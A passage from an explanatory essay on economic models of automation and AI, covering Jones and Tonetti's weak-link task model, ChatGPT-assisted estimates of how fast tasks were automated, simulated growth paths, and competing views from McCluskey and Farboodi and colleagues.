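|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
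| Software, from 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The share lost depends on the starting date. A freeze in 1987 has had less time to take effect than one in 1950, which is the main reason private business as a whole loses more than the industries within it. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The share is zero if only the moment when a firm switches to automation counts. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year, and nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

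The experiment also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast without new tasks to use them for. Inventors would presumably have turned to something else, so the 87% figure measures how much automation contributed to actual growth and is a poor guide to how an economy without new automation would have developed.

### Dating automation with a chatbot

The pace of automation is the least reliable input. To find out when machines took over each task, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes a report on them. They had decided that a team of research assistants would take too long.

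For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks, such as assembling engines or attaching tyres. It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, what percentage of each task machines did, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. For private business as a whole, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share of tasks left to people fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, an average of 1.7% a year.

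Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in the January version they described it as the key weak link in their results. If the true pace was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the minimum gap for software would be negative. Machines may still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it.

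The pace may be too high. The instructions allow only tasks that people already did in 1950, so they leave out newer work, which is where people have the advantage in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account. The answer also depends on how finely the list divides the work, and the theory doesn't specify whether managing a factory, for example, is one task or ten. Take a list of 100 tasks, of which people did 67 in 1950 and 19 in 2023. If each of those last 19 were split into two, people would have gone from doing 86 of 119 tasks to doing 38. The pace would then be only 1.1% a year, and the gap would be little more than one point.

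In the published instructions for the car industry, Jones and Tonetti also tell the chatbot to consider what fraction of "farms" had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agricultural version. The slip shows how little checking the procedure has had, though it may have done no harm. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

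### How strong the weak links are

Estimates of σ between capital and labour are an upper limit for σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that are already automated and also automate new tasks. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, while σ between tasks covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3, the average value that Gechert and colleagues recommend after correcting for publication bias. They also cite a 2025 paper by Alwyn Young, who estimated σ between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5.

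Young also finds that the effectiveness of capital seems to have fallen over time, which supports the task model itself. Jones and Tonetti find the same, with a fall of 1.0% a year in private business. It is hard to believe that real machines became less effective, but the fall is expected in a task model because automation spreads the capital stock over more tasks.

At σ = 0.5, the top of Young's range, the gap rises to 6.2 points, and freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 134% of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen. But the baseline is then at most −0.9% a year, which would mean that people had been getting worse at their work, or the economy worse organised, for seventy years. That seems unlikely, so either σ between tasks is below 0.5 or ChatGPT's pace of automation is too fast.

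The share of private-sector income going to computers is simpler evidence. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously throughout. If computers were easy to substitute for other inputs, their share should have grown as they became cheaper.

### Unlimited software

Suppose AI made software free and unlimited overnight. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* puts the gain at just 2% of GDP. When σ is 0.5, the reason is easy to see, because 1 divided by output is then a sum with one term for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of spending. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. Once it is unlimited its term disappears, the sum falls by 2%, and output rises by a factor of

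1/0.98 = 1.02

For any σ below 1, and any set of tasks with a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work, if it is a third of GDP | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Cognitive work, if it is half of GDP | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

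The essay's published version uses an example from the bottom row. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%. The 19% figure matches a σ of 0.2.

These small numbers depend on displaced workers staying idle, as did Benjamin Jones's figure of 50% in his exchange with Davidson. If everyone who makes software moved to other work and was equally good at it, the gain would rise only from 2% to 4%. The difference is much larger for cognitive work. If half of all inputs became free to do the other half of the work, output would rise by 138% at σ = 0.2, instead of 19%.

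Neither extreme is realistic. Lawyers can't become electricians overnight, but over a decade or two many people would retrain, and young people would choose other careers. So the 19% is a reasonable guide to the first few years after such a change, but a poor one to the "decade or two" in Conversable Economist's title. The example also leaves out anything unlimited software would do for research.

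*A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm, since breaking one essential link can be enough to do great damage. A bad actor with a superhuman AI software engineer could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones thinks heavy spending on safety is easy to justify. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year, before allowing for how much risk the money would remove.

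### Two simulated futures

In the full model, displaced workers move to other tasks and automation speeds up research. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The model uses a φ of −2, the estimate for the American economy. A 1% increase in ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks. It makes machines 4.1% better if the future resembles American private business since 1950, and 10% better if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

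If AI continues past patterns, growth starts at 2% in 2020 and rises slowly. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. Jones and Tonetti say growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, but a 13% gain by 2060 implies that it reaches that rate about fifteen years earlier. Jones's May 2026 slides give slightly higher figures, including a gain of 15%.

Each simulation has three versions. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, people keep 3% of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline version, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. When AI follows past patterns, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years, so nobody could tell from GDP during that time which path the economy was on.

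What happens in the baseline version depends on a feedback ratio like the threshold in the earlier models:

Φ = [0.5 + θ·s/(1 − s)]/(1 − φ)

Here θ is how much a 1% increase in ideas improves machines, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36%. If θ is 4.1, Φ is 0.95, just below the value of 1 at which growth explodes. Growth then rises extremely slowly towards Φ·n/(1 − Φ), which is 19% a year if population growth, n, is 1% a year.

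That 19% long-run rate is not a usable forecast. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, halving the pace of automation would lower Φ to about 0.6 and long-run growth to less than 2%. Their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used a σ of 0.5 and had a Φ of 1.40 and an eventual explosion. Yet the gain by 2060 in those slides was 19%, not very different from 13%. All the versions have to reproduce the same slow growth of the past, so changing σ affects the next few decades much less than the distant future.

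In the computer-industry simulation, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people keep some essential tasks forever. In the May slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the historical US rate. Its dates should therefore count from whenever machines throughout the economy begin to improve as fast as computers. If that happened in 2027, income would become infinite around 2067.

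Φ is 2.06 in this case, far above the threshold, and one might expect the explosion to follow almost at once. A simplified version with a single equation puts it

1/((Φ − 1) × starting growth) = 1/(1.06 × 0.042) = 22

years away, and the full simulation takes about 40. Ideas and capital both need time to accumulate. Machines also have to become cheaper than people at the tasks that suit machines least. When machines take over 4% of the remaining tasks each year, the number left to people halves every 17 years. Starting from 19% of tasks, people would still do nearly 5% after 35 years. The pace rises during the simulation, but growth explodes only when those last few per cent are almost gone.

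### Does AI follow the old pattern?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists take far more seriously than AI optimists do. The optimists don't have to dispute the low σ, because it only measures how much the remaining human tasks hold back output. AI could make those tasks disappear much faster without changing σ.

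In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Automating 75% of someone's tasks can raise their pay by making the rest more valuable, but automating all of them lowers it, as Jones expects for Uber drivers. Past data come almost entirely from partial automation. They can be used to estimate how much the tasks left to people hold back production, but they are little help in estimating how long a general-purpose machine would leave any task to people.

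Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, made this argument in July 2026 after hearing Jones speak. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. Jones and Tonetti had by then lowered σ to 0.2, but McCluskey thinks σ will stop mattering once people no longer do the tasks that limit output. He focuses on the pace of automation. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of AI that learns many kinds of work. He cites measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, showing that AI can complete ever longer tasks, and he expects the same trend in physical work. He thinks robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030.

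In the model, with σ at 0.3, automation produces growth of 30% a year only if machines take over about 21% of the remaining tasks each year, which halves people's tasks in about three years. That is five times the pace in the computer industry. Once machines do everything, growth depends on how fast the economy can build them. If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth of 30% requires each dollar of machinery to produce $1.75 of output a year. Today a dollar of capital produces about $0.40, with people's help. Growth that fast would therefore require robots that are very cheap as well as capable, or much more saving.

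McCluskey's argument is strong for cognitive work, because a model that allows only 2% of remaining tasks to be automated each year is too slow to match how quickly AI has taken over coding. His case for physical work is weaker. He argues that robots now mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering, and he cites two research systems that handle objects with some dexterity. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after driverless vehicles finished the American military's 2005 desert race.

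Jones and Tonetti list work that they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. He accepts that people may keep caring for dementia patients or playing sport, but doubts that this would hold back industrial expansion. He may be right, since robots can build factories whether or not people still do the caring and teaching. But if families still want human carers and teachers, and other goods are poor substitutes for them, Baumol's cost disease will slow growth in what people consume even while industry grows quickly.

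### When machines learn from use

In both of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, research makes machines better. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines instead need data to learn a task, as current AI does, and people produce that data whenever they do the task. A law firm's past cases can train a system to do legal work, for example, so workers help to train their own replacements.

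If tasks are complements, machines eventually take over practically all of them. The economy has to keep performing every essential task, including those that machines still do poorly, and doing so adds to the data. Weak links therefore ensure that the last tasks get automated in this model, whereas they delay growth in Jones and Tonetti's. If tasks replace each other easily and more data keep improving machines strongly enough, the economy can instead concentrate its machines on the few tasks with the most data and leave the rest to people permanently.

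Farboodi and colleagues show that when the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law, so full automation takes a long time. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, it might fall from 20% in year 10 to 10% in year 20, 5% in year 40 and 2.5% in year 80. If it instead kept halving every ten years, it would reach 2.5% in year 40. Machines can do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply at the market price of computing.

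Once the economy can also build more capital, growth instead explodes at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, returns to extra data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly. Data never wear out, and they improve the machines already in use and open up new tasks for them. Unlike in Nordhaus's model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) doesn't have to start above 1, because automation eventually makes the two perfect substitutes.

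The model has no calibrated dates, so it can't be used to tell whether an explosion would come in 2040 or 2140. It does show that knowing how far data from one task improve machines at others would help to settle this. If some chain of these spillovers links every task to every other, full automation follows at any σ. McCluskey's forecast in effect assumes that the links are strong. If they are strong only within a core of related tasks, machines can take over the core quickly while people continue to do most of the work elsewhere. The core might include programming and mathematics but not nursing or rewiring.

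The two models also differ on wages. In Jones and Tonetti's model, wages for the remaining tasks rise as long as the people who do them are the scarce input. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, wages rise at first and then stagnate, even while output explodes. As workers crowd into the remaining tasks, they produce the data that let machines take over those tasks too. In the long run, the loss of tasks cancels out what workers gain from better machines elsewhere.
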